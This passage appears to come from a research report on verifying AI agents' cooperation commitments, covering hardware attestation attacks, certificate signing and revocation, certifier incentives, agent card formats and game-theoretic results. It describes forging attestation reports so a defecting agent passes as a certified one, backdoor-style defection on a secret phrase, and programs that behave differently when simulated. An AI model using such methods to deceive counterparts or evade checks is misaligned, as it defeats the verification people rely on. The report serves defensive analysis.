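| WireTap | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon processors | Obtained attestation keys and forged reports |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors | Obtained attestation keys and forged reports |
| TEE.fail | AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 EPYC processors | Obtained signing keys from software inside a protected virtual machine |
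| TEE.fail | NVIDIA Confidential Computing, for graphics processors | Passed attestation while running work without protection |

SGX protects individual programs, while TDX and SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues obtained Intel keys that could be used to vouch for any program, whereas the AMD keys they obtained belonged to software running under AMD's protection. Their NVIDIA result relied on forged Intel reports. They also carried out the two-machine trick on real products by passing off an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own.

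Earlier work estimated that the necessary equipment cost about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues argue that hobbyists can carry out the attack for under $1,000. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an online essay by an employee of Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses enclaves, reports attack times of under 45 minutes for WireTap and about 15 minutes for TEE.fail. The WireTap researchers used a forged report to join a blockchain's test network and received the secret from which the network derives its keys. The TEE.fail researchers forged a report with nonsensical measurements that still passed at Intel's highest level of trust.

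An owner with a stolen attestation key could defeat the exchange described above. The owner runs DefectBot but uses the stolen key to sign a report containing CertBot's measurement, the counterpart's nonce and a public key the owner chose. Every check succeeds because the signature is valid and the maker's certificate is genuine. DefectBot can also sign its moves with the matching secret key.

The makers don't regard this as a failure of their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the affected processors and repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. In a statement on the earlier attacks, Intel declined to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no fix because such attacks are out of scope. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has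 indicated that it can't fix current processors by updating their internal software. Machines already in use will therefore remain vulnerable until they're retired.

When researchers announced TEE.fail, there was no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack, according to the security news site The Hacker News. Even so, according to the Ritual employee's essay, every affected blockchain network that published a response either already restricted who could join, rather than admitting anyone with a valid report, or added such restrictions afterwards.

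### When the owner has a reason to lie

The makers' position makes more sense for the usual customer, a business renting a cloud server. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that enclaves separate the company running the chip from the company securing it and from the customer whose data it processes. Such a business mostly worries about intruders and dishonest staff who have access to the software. The cloud company guards the building and would lose customers if its own technicians attacked the machines.

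A counterpart relying on a cooperation certificate may need protection from the owner of the machine. An owner who can forge a report gains by defecting, and has plenty of time to tamper with the machine unobserved. Birkholz and colleagues note that people often trust a device on their own premises when they wouldn't trust the same device in somebody else's hands.

A stolen key also works more than once. If cheating earns an extra dollar each time, $1,000 of equipment pays for itself after 1,000 encounters, ignoring the owner's time and the risk of getting caught. Limiting the stakes of each encounter therefore gives little protection if an agent can deal with many strangers in a day.

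Attestation can still catch an honest owner's mistakes, such as loading the wrong version. It also stops an owner who would lie if that only meant editing a file, but who lacks the skill or determination to attack the hardware. It can't show that an owner with something substantial to gain is telling the truth.

### Keeping the machine out of the owner's hands

The most direct remedy is for both owners to rent machines from a host that neither of them controls. Each owner can then choose the software but can't touch the hardware. Large cloud companies have guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance, which make an attack much harder to carry out unnoticed. A dishonest employee could still attack the machines, and a government might force the host to help. A host can also have interests of its own. If an Amazon agent runs in an Amazon data centre, the counterpart must again trust the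 agent's owner.

Hosting helps only if the counterpart can tell where the machine is. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the major cloud companies differ in whether they prove this. Amazon signs Nitro reports itself, so an owner can't produce one at home. Microsoft's Azure provides a signature showing that a machine is in its cloud, but the underlying hardware report measures Microsoft's software layer instead of the customer's. Google's standard protected machines have no signature that ties them to Google's buildings. According to the essay, anyone could run Google's published firmware in a basement and get a report that looks exactly like one from a Google data centre.

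Intel has published a way for any hosting company to sign a statement that it controls a particular machine. This would let smaller hosts compete with the large cloud companies, but according to the essay, the software is unreleased. Resetting the machine gives it a new identity, so a report forged under the old identity no longer matches a current statement. A separate project, Proof of Cloud, sends people to confirm that a machine is in a particular provider's care. It's already operating, but someone has to check each processor individually.

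Another option is to run CertBot on several machines, made by different companies and run by different operators, and to accept its move only if all the reports agree. A forger would then have to defeat every machine. This works well for a public program that always gives the same output for the same input, as CertBot does, but not for an owner with secrets to protect, because each additional operator could leak them.

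For this purpose, independent operators matter more than independent hardware makers. Different makers' hardware can share a weakness, and TEE.fail affected both Intel and AMD. Even without a shared weakness, an owner who has all the machines at home can attack them one by one.

The counterpart has to know which measurement to expect, and a public log of approved software lets everyone see the same list of versions. If people can also rebuild the program from its published source and get the same measurement, they can check that the approved version contains nothing unexpected. Google publishes signed measurements of its firmware but not the source code, so customers can confirm that they have the version Google intended but can't easily check what it does. A log can't be used to detect a forged report, because the forger can copy an approved measurement.

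| Remedy | Stops the owner from forging reports at home? | Whom the counterpart has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral host with signed proof of location | Yes, if the counterpart rejects machines without it | The host and whoever confirms the location |
| Several makers, all with the owner | Only if the owner can't defeat them all | Every maker's resistance to physical attack |
| Several independent operators | Yes, if each operator proves its machine's location | At least one honest operator |
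| Public log of software | No | The people who review the approved versions |

None of these would let an owner prove what a machine at home is running without relying on someone else to vouch for it. The Trustless TEE Initiative is working on open hardware that would protect its keys even from someone who has the chip, but according to the essay, this is years away. For now, a counterpart can either trust a host or accept that the owner might be running a program other than the declared one.

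## Signatures, certifiers and keys

Many agents will never have a proof that they honour S, the claim that a program cooperates with every program whose certificate for S the checker accepts. An agent's owner could instead pay a certifier to examine it and sign a statement about it. Counterparts would rely on the certifier to be competent and honest, and to keep its signing key secret.

### What a signature proves

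A digital signature depends on a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. In a toy example of RSA, one of the oldest methods, the certifier publishes 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret.

1. The certifier computes a hash of its statement. Suppose the hash is 4.
2. It raises 4 to the power 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature.
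3. A counterpart raises 16 to the power 3, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash of the statement it received.

If somebody alters the statement on the way and its hash becomes 5, the match fails. To work out the secret 7, a forger would need the factors of 33. Those are easy to find, but nobody knows a practical way to factor the 600-digit numbers in real keys.

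A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly this statement, but not that the statement is true. DefectBot's owner can sign the false statement "this program honours S", and the signature will still verify.

### From examination to revocation

Suppose a company's language-model agent decides whether to open a folder to other companies' agents, and the company wants a certificate that it cooperates.

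The certifier first examines the agent. It can read the code and prompts, find out who can change them, and run the agent against test counterparts. If the agent cooperates in every one of 1,000 random tests, the certifier can be 95% confident that it would defect against fewer than about 0.3% of similar counterparts. This result is weaker than S, which allows no exceptions, and the tests could easily miss an agent that defects when it reads a secret phrase. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) recommends that certificates contain only claims that somebody can feasibly establish. An honest certifier would therefore sign the test result and let counterparts decide whether it is good enough.

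The certifier then issues the certificate, which contains the claim, a fingerprint of the program, the agent's public key, a serial number, and start and end dates.

When the agent presents the certificate, the counterpart replies with a random number, which the agent signs with its private key. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways an attacker might abuse an agent's ID. The attacker might alter it in transit, forge one in the issuer's name, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. The certifier's signature prevents alteration and forgery, and the signed random number stops an outsider from using a copied certificate. However, the owner holds the agent's key and can let DefectBot sign with it, unless the key exists only inside attested hardware. The paper also notes that an ID that withstands all three attacks can still be inaccurate, because its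 author may have made a mistake.

Next the counterpart checks the chain of signatures. A certifier usually keeps its most valuable key, the root key, offline. It uses the root key to sign a certificate for a working key, and the working key to sign certificates for agents. The counterpart checks the agent's certificate with the working key, and the working key's certificate with the root key. The root key must already be on the counterpart's own list of accepted issuers, since there is no higher key to check it with. The working key's certificate must also state that its holder may issue certificates, because without that rule any certified agent could certify other agents.

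The counterpart compares the certificate's validity dates with its own clock. Expiry limits how long a mistaken certificate can do harm and gives the certifier an occasion to re-examine the agent.

If the owner changes the program before the expiry date, the certifier has to revoke the certificate. It can publish a list of revoked serial numbers or answer queries about one certificate at a time. Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer of certificates for websites, shut down its query service in August 2025 and now publishes only lists. With either method, the counterpart has to decide what to do when it can't get an answer. Web browsers usually accept the certificate anyway, so an attacker who can block the connection can keep using a revoked one. An agent that defects unless it gets an answer is safer, but then a fault at the certifier leaves both players with a payoff of 1 instead of 3.

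### One signature or several

With a self-signed certificate, the owner vouches for their own agent. A counterpart can still recognise the same key later and recall how its holder behaved. This doesn't help in a one-off game, and an owner with a bad record can easily create a new key.

A third party's signature adds the judgement of someone with a reputation to lose. Whether several signatures are better still depends largely on how the counterpart combines them. Suppose three certifiers each have an independent 0.5% chance of losing control of their key in a given year.

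| The counterpart accepts | Chance that an attacker has enough keys |
|---|---|
| A signature from any one of the three | 1.5% |
| Signatures from any two | 0.0075% |
| Signatures from all three | 0.0000125% |

If all three signatures are required and each certifier's service is unavailable 1% of the time, cooperation fails in about 3% of encounters. The earlier calculation covers only stolen keys. Three certifiers who run the same tests will miss the same secret phrase, so their three signatures give little more assurance than one.

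Existing software often uses the most lenient rule, under which one valid signature is enough. AG2, a toolkit for building agents, applies this rule to signed descriptions of agents, according to its *card signing* guide. The rule suits the guide's purpose, which is to let an owner replace a key without cutting off anyone who still relies on the old one. A counterpart that wants two independent opinions needs a stricter rule.

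### Formats in use and on paper

The signed descriptions in AG2 are the Agent Cards of the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard that lets agents from different companies find each other and hand over tasks. Each agent publishes its card at a standard address. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) describes version 1.0, from March 2026, as the first stable specification. That version was still current when Ghumare (2026) wrote the developer guide *A2A v1.0*. In August, A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) announced the project's move to the Agentic AI Foundation. More than 150 organisations support the standard, but Rijo's *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026) reports that only 5 of 22 AI firms use it.

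To sign a card, the owner first puts it into a canonical form, with a fixed order of fields and fixed spacing, so that the same content always produces the same hash. Extra spaces, which stopped Howard's programs from cooperating, don't change the hash. The owner then signs the result and attaches the signature, noting which key to check it with and where to find that key.

The Linux Foundation's announcement presents signed cards as a way to verify identity, but according to Ghumare, a valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card, and the client must decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key. In an attack called shadowing, an attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address where clients send their work. The attacker can sign the copy with their own key and direct clients to that key, and the signature will be valid, so clients must know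 beforehand which keys to accept. *Signature-Keys*, an IETF draft from August 2026, notes that the general standard for signing web messages deliberately leaves key distribution to each application. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a software company's blog post, says operators also need rules for revocation.

Agent Cards have no field for a cooperation policy. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists the required fields, which include the agent's name, version, capabilities, skills and network addresses. Signatures are optional, and the list contains no expiry date. A skill consists of a name, a description, tags and examples, and the standard doesn't define what any of them mean. Adding the tag "cooperates" would be a very crude declaration by name. The protocol allows extensions, so developers could define one containing the claim S, the program's fingerprint and a certificate,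 but only agents that supported the extension could interpret it.

A certificate with many fields may also reveal more than its owner wants. *Agent-SD-JWT*, another IETF draft (February 2026), proposes cards that let owners choose which fields to show. The issuer combines each field with a random number, hashes the result and signs the hash. To reveal a field, the owner sends it with its random number, and the counterpart recomputes the hash. An owner could, for example, show that a certifier had vouched for S while keeping the list of tools private. Such drafts lapse after six months unless somebody renews them.

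*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a file, called a policy card, that tells an agent what it may and must not do. Each rule allows an action, denies it or sends it to a person for approval. For example, a bank's payment agent may pay a familiar recipient up to 2,000 pounds if the risk score and several other checks are satisfactory. The card has start and end dates, and the operator stores its hash in a registry so that nobody can change the rules unnoticed.

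A Policy Card has ten main sections, none of which is for cooperation with other agents, and the format does not allow others. The closest is the obligations section, which lists actions that must always happen under stated conditions. An owner could write there that the agent opens the folder whenever the checker accepts a counterpart's certificate. The card contains instructions for the agent but gives a counterpart no evidence that the agent follows them. Mavračić leaves it to future versions to add zero-knowledge proofs of obedience.

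The two papers by Chan and co-authors propose a whole system but don't define a file format. The 2024 paper gives each running instance of an AI system, such as one chat session, an ID that a deployer can link to certifications, documentation, past incidents and any related instances. In one scenario, a trusted auditor reads an agent's history, confirms that nobody has given it malicious instructions, and adds a certification that the other party sees before continuing. The 2025 paper addresses cooperation more directly. It suggests that if agents can choose to deal only with others that hold certificates for socially useful properties, such as using cooperation mechanisms, developers will have a reason to build agents with those properties.

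| Format | What it states | Field for a cooperation policy |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Card, version 1.0 | Skills, capabilities and addresses | No, but an extension could add one |
| Policy Card | Permissions, prohibitions and obligations | No, but an obligation could express one |
| Agent ID (2024 proposal) | Documentation, incidents and related instances | No |
| Agent certificate (2025 proposal) | Examples include tools, autonomy and data handling | No, though the paper mentions cooperation mechanisms |

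### When certified sites were worse

A new field would be easy to add, but making sure that certifiers fill it in truthfully is harder, and the history of website certification is discouraging. TRUSTe sold websites a seal for their privacy practices. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Benjamin Edelman, 2009) compared sites that had the seal with sites that didn't, using data from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites for spam, unwanted software and similar abuses. Of the certified sites, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

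The sites TRUSTe certified were still worse when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites, so the difference wasn't just due to the kind of business that buys a seal. A rival scheme, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements, and its seal did indicate slightly better sites. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission charged that TRUSTe had failed to carry out promised annual reviews more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013, and the company agreed to pay $200,000.

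Lax certification attracts defectors more than cooperators. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent without a certificate gets 1 against CertBot, the program that cooperates only with certified programs. With a certificate, an honest cooperator gets 3, a gain of 2, but DefectBot gets 4, a gain of 3. If the certifier doesn't examine anybody and charges the equivalent of 2.5 points per encounter, only defectors will buy. Examination has to make a certificate harder for a defector to get than for a cooperator, by more than the extra point a defector gains from having one.

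Edelman's study shows a correlation among websites, and most of the certified sites were fine. But nobody has yet run a market in cooperation certificates, so the study is still the best available evidence on what happens when the people being certified pay the certifier.

### What a certifier chooses to reveal

A certifier can also be honest but uninformative. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies a certifier that can test quality perfectly and announces in advance its fee and what it will disclose. Suppose agents' values to a partner are spread evenly between $0 and $100, and partners pay what they expect an agent to be worth. They assume any agent without a certificate is worth $0, so they pay it nothing.

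If the certifier reveals each agent's exact value, it earns the most by charging a fee of $50. Only agents worth at least $50 will pay this, so half of the agents buy and the certifier earns an average of $25 per agent in the market. If the certifier instead gives everyone the same certificate, the certificates are accurate but contain no information, so partners pay the average value, $50, for any certified agent. Even the worst agent will then pay a fee of just under $50, so everyone buys and the certifier earns almost twice as much.

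Under other conditions in Lizzeri's model, the certifier reveals only whether quality exceeds a minimum standard. Competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. When everyone has the same certificate, a rival can offer to reveal the exact values of the best agents, who are worth more than the average. Once they switch to the rival, the average falls, and the best of the remaining agents have the same reason to switch.

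A certifier that must either sign the claim S or refuse has less room to be vague. But it may be able to choose the claim, and a monopoly certifier would earn more from one that almost every agent satisfies than from a stricter one.

### When a certifier refuses a bribe

Lizzeri's certifier follows the disclosure policy it announces. Roland Strausz (2005), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, examines when a certifier will refuse a client's bribe for a false certificate. Strausz finds that it will refuse only if it has enough future income to lose.

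Let F be the certifier's yearly profit from honest work, and let δ (delta) be the value today of a dollar that arrives in a year. If the certifier takes a bribe b and everyone finds out, nobody will pay for its certificates again. Those lost profits are worth

> δF + δ²F + δ³F + … = δF / (1 − δ).

The certifier refuses if b is less than this sum. If there is only a probability q that anyone exposes the bribe, the certifier refuses if

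> b < q × δF / (1 − δ).

Suppose a certifier examines 1,000 agents a year, charges $200 for each and spends $150 on each examination. Its yearly profit is $50,000. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, its future profits are worth 9 × $50,000 = $450,000. If exposure is certain, it will refuse any bribe below that amount, but if the chance of exposure is 10%, a bribe of more than $45,000 is enough.

Using the same numbers, a certifier that skips examinations for a year saves 1,000 × $150 = $150,000. It gains if the chance of exposure is below one in three. Skipping examinations doesn't require anyone to offer the certifier anything, and TRUSTe's missed reviews look more like this than like bribery.

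Suppose a competitor forces the fee down to $160. The certifier's yearly profit falls to $10,000, and it will refuse only bribes below $90,000, even when exposure is certain. If the fee just covers the cost, the certifier has no future profit to lose. Strausz concludes that honest certification requires high prices, sometimes higher than an ordinary monopolist would charge. A single large certifier also has more reason to stay honest, because with ten times as many clients it risks ten times as much future profit each time it takes a bribe. Competition therefore eases Lizzeri's problem but worsens Strausz's.

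Neither model guarantees honesty in practice. Several clients might bribe the certifier at once, and a certifier that is about to close has no future fees to protect. Chan and colleagues suggest supervising certifiers and requiring them to be open about their methods, which would make dishonesty more likely to be exposed.

### An honest certifier loses control of its key

An honest certifier can still issue false certificates if somebody breaks into its computers. This happened in 2011 to DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates for websites, including those of the Dutch government. A website's certificate shows that a particular public key belongs to its domain name. An attacker who has a false certificate and controls part of the network can pose as the site and read what its visitors send.

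Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, found that the intruder entered DigiNotar's network in June and issued a false certificate covering Google's websites on 10 July. At least 531 false certificates followed. The intruder could sign certificates without copying DigiNotar's private keys, which were in dedicated hardware, because the computers connected to that hardware could use the keys to sign. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it found, but it missed the one for Google and told neither the public nor the browser makers.

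At the end of August, a Gmail user in Iran reported a warning from Google's Chrome browser. Chrome showed the warning because DigiNotar wasn't on its built-in list of issuers allowed to vouch for Google's sites. Other browsers accepted the certificate because its chain led to a root key on their lists of trusted keys. By then, computers at about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, had encountered the false certificate. DigiNotar revoked it on 29 August, 50 days after the intruder issued it.

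Revoking the known false certificates could not undo all the damage, because the intruder had tampered with DigiNotar's records and nobody could be sure of having a complete list. DigiNotar's query service also answered "good" for any serial number that wasn't on its list of revoked ones, including numbers it had no record of issuing. Browser makers therefore stopped accepting DigiNotar altogether, which also disabled its honest customers' certificates. The company went bankrupt in September.

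### Public logs and shorter lifetimes

Google's Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper responded with *Certificate Transparency* (2013), a system of public logs in which anyone can look up the certificates issued for a domain. If Google finds a certificate for its domain that it never requested, it knows something is wrong. An issuer submits each certificate to a log, which returns a signed and dated promise to include it, usually within 24 hours. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected new certificates without such promises.

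To keep its operator from quietly removing an entry, the log hashes every certificate, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. Changing any certificate changes this final hash. To prove that a certificate is in a log of eight, the operator supplies three other hashes, from which anyone can recompute the final one. For a log of a billion certificates, 30 hashes are enough. An operator could still show different versions of the log to different people, so observers need to compare the final hashes they receive.

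The industry has also shortened the lifetime of website certificates. The CA/Browser Forum, in which issuers and browser makers agree on common rules, set the following limits.

| Certificates issued from | Longest lifetime |
|---|---|
| September 2020 | 398 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

Even under the 2029 limit, the false Google certificate would have expired only three days earlier. Short lifetimes help more against false certificates that nobody discovers, and they make revocation less important. An agent could renew its certificate every day, but the certifier would probably not repeat a full examination each time, so a daily renewal would mostly confirm that nobody had reported a problem.

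### Every accepted issuer adds a risk

DigiNotar could vouch for Google without ever having dealt with it. In such a system, a counterpart is only as safe as the weakest issuer on its list. If each of n issuers independently has a 0.5% chance of compromise in a year, the chance that at least one fails is

> 1 − 0.995ⁿ.

| Accepted issuers | Chance of at least one compromise in a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
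| 10 | 4.9% |
| 50 | 22% |
| 100 | 39% |

The 0.5% figure is illustrative, and real failures aren't independent, since many issuers may use the same software. But each certifier an agent accepts still gives defectors another way in. This is a problem for certificates of cooperation, because an agent that wants to cooperate widely has to accept the certifiers that strangers use. With certificates, the agent doesn't need a recogniser for every cooperation scheme, but it has to decide whether to trust each certifier.

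An agent that checks certificates can limit the damage from a failed issuer by requiring signatures from two different issuers. With 100 issuers on its list, the chance that at least two fail in the same year is about 9%. It can also accept each issuer only for certain agents, as Chrome did for Google's sites, but someone then has to maintain a list of which issuers may certify which agents.

### What a log can't do in a one-off game

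A log of cooperation certificates would let an owner notice if somebody obtained a certificate in the name of the owner's agent. It would also let researchers compare the number of certificates a certifier issues with the number of examinations its staff could carry out.

However, DefectBot's owner can get a false certificate without impersonating anyone, by bribing a certifier or finding a careless one to issue it in DefectBot's own name. In DigiNotar's case, Google was the victim and could recognise the false entry. Here the entry names only the party that asked for it, which has no reason to report it. Anyone who knows the program's text can look for a mistake, but if the text is secret, outsiders can't distinguish the false entry from any other.

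Somebody therefore has to catch the agent defecting. Signed moves would help, because a victim could publish DefectBot's signed D next to the certificate that promised C. The signed move would also have to include a hash of the victim's own certificate, or DefectBot's owner could claim that the victim's certificate never arrived and so the promise didn't apply.

Exposing a false certificate sooner reduces the bribe its owner can afford to offer. Suppose DefectBot meets 1,000 counterparts a day and gains an extra dollar from each by defecting. If the certifier takes 50 days to revoke the certificate, as DigiNotar did, the owner gains $50,000 and can offer more than $45,000, the largest bribe the certifier in the example would refuse when its chance of exposure is 10%. If victims' reports lead the certifier to revoke the certificate after 10 days, the owner gains only $10,000, which is too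 little to cover a bribe the certifier would accept.

An intruder with access to the certifier's key can issue a false certificate without bribing anyone. The log may contain the certificate within a day, and the first victim may publish the evidence within minutes. By then that victim has already received a payoff of 0, and a one-off game has no next round in which to respond.

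## How published declarations change what agents choose

An owner has a reason to publish a cooperation policy only if counterparts respond to it. Counterparts have a reason to respond only if agents that declare cooperation are more likely to cooperate. When a declaration comes without evidence, defectors can easily make it worthless.

### Defectors can copy a bare declaration

Suppose an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma publishes the sentence "I cooperate with anyone who publishes this sentence". This may persuade a counterpart to cooperate, but defecting still gives the agent a better outcome whatever the counterpart does. The agent therefore does best to publish the sentence and then defect, so counterparts can't use the sentence to tell who will cooperate.

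*Efficiency in Evolutionary Games* (Robson, 1990) showed that such a signal can still work for a while in populations where successful strategies spread. In a population where everybody defects, a few newcomers adopt a "secret handshake": they cooperate with anyone who gives the same signal and defect against everyone else. Later, imitators copy the signal but defect against everybody. With the payoffs used so far, each strategy earns the following.

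| Strategy | Against a defector | Against a handshaker | Against an imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Handshaker | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Imitator | 1 | 4 | 1 |

If handshakers make up 10% of the population and defectors the rest, handshakers average 1.2 and defectors 1, so handshakers spread. But the first imitator averages 1.3. If handshakers have a share h of the population and imitators a share m, handshakers earn 2h − m more than defectors, and imitators always earn h + m more than handshakers. Once there are more than twice as many imitators as handshakers, defectors also earn more than handshakers.

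Robson concludes that in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the handshake produces mutual cooperation only temporarily. It has a lasting effect in coordination games, where a population can get stuck in a poor stable outcome even though a better one is also stable. Handshakers play the better one with each other, and an imitator who played anything else against them would do worse.

In *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999) model a signal, or "handshake", that lowers the sender's payoff. After imitators have made one handshake useless, a new group can arise with a different one that the imitators don't know, so the population cycles between cooperation and defection. In the working paper, they find that cooperation occurs half the time on average as new strategies become extremely rare. In the journal version, which has the same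 title, they claim only "a positive fraction of the time". Their simulations with more frequent new strategies sometimes produced long periods of cooperation. A larger benefit from mutual cooperation and a smaller temptation to defect generally increased cooperation, although in some cases a larger temptation increased it.

These results come from mathematical models and simulations of evolving populations. The cycle depends on imitators needing time to discover each new handshake, but anyone can copy a published declaration the day it appears. Keeping the declaration secret would slow the imitators down, but it would also prevent strangers who wanted to cooperate from using it.

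### When a certificate is worth having

If defectors can't get certificates, there are no imitators, and programs that cooperate only with certified programs earn 2h more points per encounter than defectors, where h is now the share of certified programs. If having a certificate lowers a program's score by c points per encounter, getting one is worthwhile only when h is greater than c/2. When c is 0.2, more than 10% of the population must already have certificates before another owner gains by getting one. No owner wants to be first, even though everybody would be better off if all of them had certificates, with 2.8 points each instead of 1.

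Ignoring costs, honest certificate holders still do better than uncertified defectors as long as there are fewer than two false certificates for every genuine one. However, holders of false certificates do better than honest holders by h + m per encounter, so their numbers will grow unless a false certificate costs that much more to get than a genuine one. When everybody has a certificate, h + m is 1, so a certifier's examination has to offset an advantage of one point per encounter.

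### A binding attestation in the Stag Hunt

The owners who are waiting for each other to get certificates are in what game theorists call a Stag Hunt. Two hunters must work together to catch a stag, but each can catch hares alone.

| | Player 2 hunts stag | Player 2 hunts hares |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 hunts hares** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the Stag Hunt, unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who expects the other to cooperate does best to cooperate too. But hunting stag, the cooperative choice, is risky. If the other player is equally likely to hunt stag or hares, hunting stag earns 2 on average and hunting hares earns 2.5. Hunting stag is the better choice only if the other player is more than two-thirds likely to hunt stag too.

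A promise alone doesn't show that a player will hunt stag. A player who has decided to hunt hares still gains by promising to hunt stag, because hunting hares earns 3 if the other player believes the promise and hunts stag, but 2 if both hunt hares.

In *Lean-Verified Handshake* (2026), Ondras makes the promise binding. All agents act through a wrapper program, and each attests either Cooperate or Defect. Ondras uses Lean, the proof-checking language that Duclaux and colleagues also used, to prove that attesting Cooperate weakly dominates attesting Defect: it is never worse and sometimes better. Mutual cooperation is also the only Nash equilibrium that the players can't improve on without making somebody worse off. The result covers every two-player game with the Stag Hunt's order of payoffs, even if the players' payoffs differ, and extends to games with more players.

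A very simple wrapper has this effect. It hunts stag for both players if both attest Cooperate, and otherwise hunts hares for both.

| | Player 2 attests Cooperate | Player 2 attests Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 attests Cooperate** | 4, 4 | 2, 2 |
| **Player 1 attests Defect** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

A player who attests Cooperate now earns 4 if the other player does the same and 2 otherwise, while a player who attests Defect always earns 2. Nobody can end up hunting the stag alone. Both players attesting Defect is still an equilibrium, since neither gains by changing alone, but a player who sees any chance that the other will attest Cooperate should do the same. Attesting Cooperate is no longer dominant if doing so lowers a player's payoff even slightly. If it lowers the payoff by 0.2, attesting Cooperate is the better choice only when the probability that the other player will do the same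 is above 10%.

The theorem assumes that the attestations are true. Ondras states this assumption as a formal condition, TrustedOracle, which anyone applying the theorem has to prove for their own source of attestations. The formalization includes one source that meets the condition and one that doesn't, which shows that the condition can be met but doesn't hold automatically. According to the companion paper *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean*, this is the only trust assumption in the development, and all 56 formal components otherwise rest on Lean's standard axioms.

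Without the assumption, a player could attest Cooperate and then hunt hares outside the wrapper. An honest player who attested Cooperate would then get 0 instead of the 2 from attesting Defect, so attesting Cooperate would no longer be weakly dominant. If a fraction e of Cooperate attestations are false, responding with Cooperate earns 4(1 − e) on average, which is more than the 2 from Defect only when e is below one half. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same wrapper, a liar would get 4 where an honest player gets 3, so lying would probably be more common.

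Ondras only sketches how hardware attestation or digital identity credentials might serve as the oracle. Researchers have already forged hardware attestations with cheap equipment, so a real system would still have to solve the hardest part, which is building a reliable oracle.

### Revealing secrets on a condition

So far the players have known everything about each other except their moves. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies players who also have private information, which they may be afraid to reveal. The paper adapts an example about war, and this report adds the numbers that follow.

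Two countries dispute a territory worth 100. Country 1 proposes a division. If Country 2 rejects it, they go to war, and each loses 10 by fighting. Country 2 has a 70% chance of winning if its army is strong and a 30% chance if its army is weak, and only Country 2 knows how strong its army is. Its expected payoff from war is therefore 60 with a strong army and 20 with a weak one.

Country 1 could offer 60, which Country 2 would accept whether it is weak or strong, and keep 40. It could instead offer 20, which only a weak Country 2 would accept. If Country 1 thinks there is a 25% chance that Country 2 is strong, the low offer earns it 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 20 = 65 on average. So it offers 20, and a strong Country 2 goes to war. In that war, Country 2 expects 60 and Country 1 expects 20, although they could have divided 100.

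A strong Country 2 would like to prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover which of two places is its weak point. Country 1 won't attack at random, because it would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one. Once it knows the weak point, it will attack. If Country 2 loses another 20 as a result, a strong Country 2 that admits inspectors ends up with 40, so it prefers to keep them out and fight.

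DiGiovanni and Clifton give each player a commitment device with two rules, one for whom the player reveals its information to and one for how the player acts. Both rules can depend on the other players' devices. Country 2 can now admit inspectors on condition that Country 1's device rules out a surprise attack and gives Country 2 a share of 70 if it is strong. Country 1 then gets 30 instead of the 20 it expected from war, and Country 2 gets 70 instead of 60.

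The theorem covers any number of players. A feasible outcome, efficient or not, can arise in equilibrium if and only if it gives each player, whatever their private information, at least as much as they could secure against the other players' harshest joint punishment. If all the players' devices match, the devices share information and play the agreed actions. If one player submits a different device, the others share information, hide it from that player and carry out the punishment.

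DiGiovanni and Clifton assume that disclosure is verifiable, so a player can stay silent but can't present false information. This removes an additional requirement that would apply if players had no way to disclose information, which is that an outcome must give nobody a reason to lie about their type. They also assume that the devices are binding and that the players share a source of random numbers.

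Conditional disclosure also helps with the problem Peters and Szentes found, in which a contract revealed its owner's private information, so the other player did better to wait for that information and then choose freely. The owner can prevent this by revealing the information only to a player who is already bound. In the war example, a zero-knowledge proof that the army is strong would be enough by itself, because it wouldn't reveal the weak point.

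The matching devices have the same weakness as the exact-copy program, so DiGiovanni and Clifton also construct a more flexible program. It extends GroundedFairBot, which copies its opponent's move but occasionally cooperates without checking that move. The new program checks whether all the others disclose their information and play their agreed parts, and punishes them if they don't. With more than two players, simulations could multiply endlessly, so the program uses a shared random signal that makes all simulations at the same depth stop together. The signal doesn't reveal the depth to a program, because otherwise the program could cooperate when simulated and defect in the real game.

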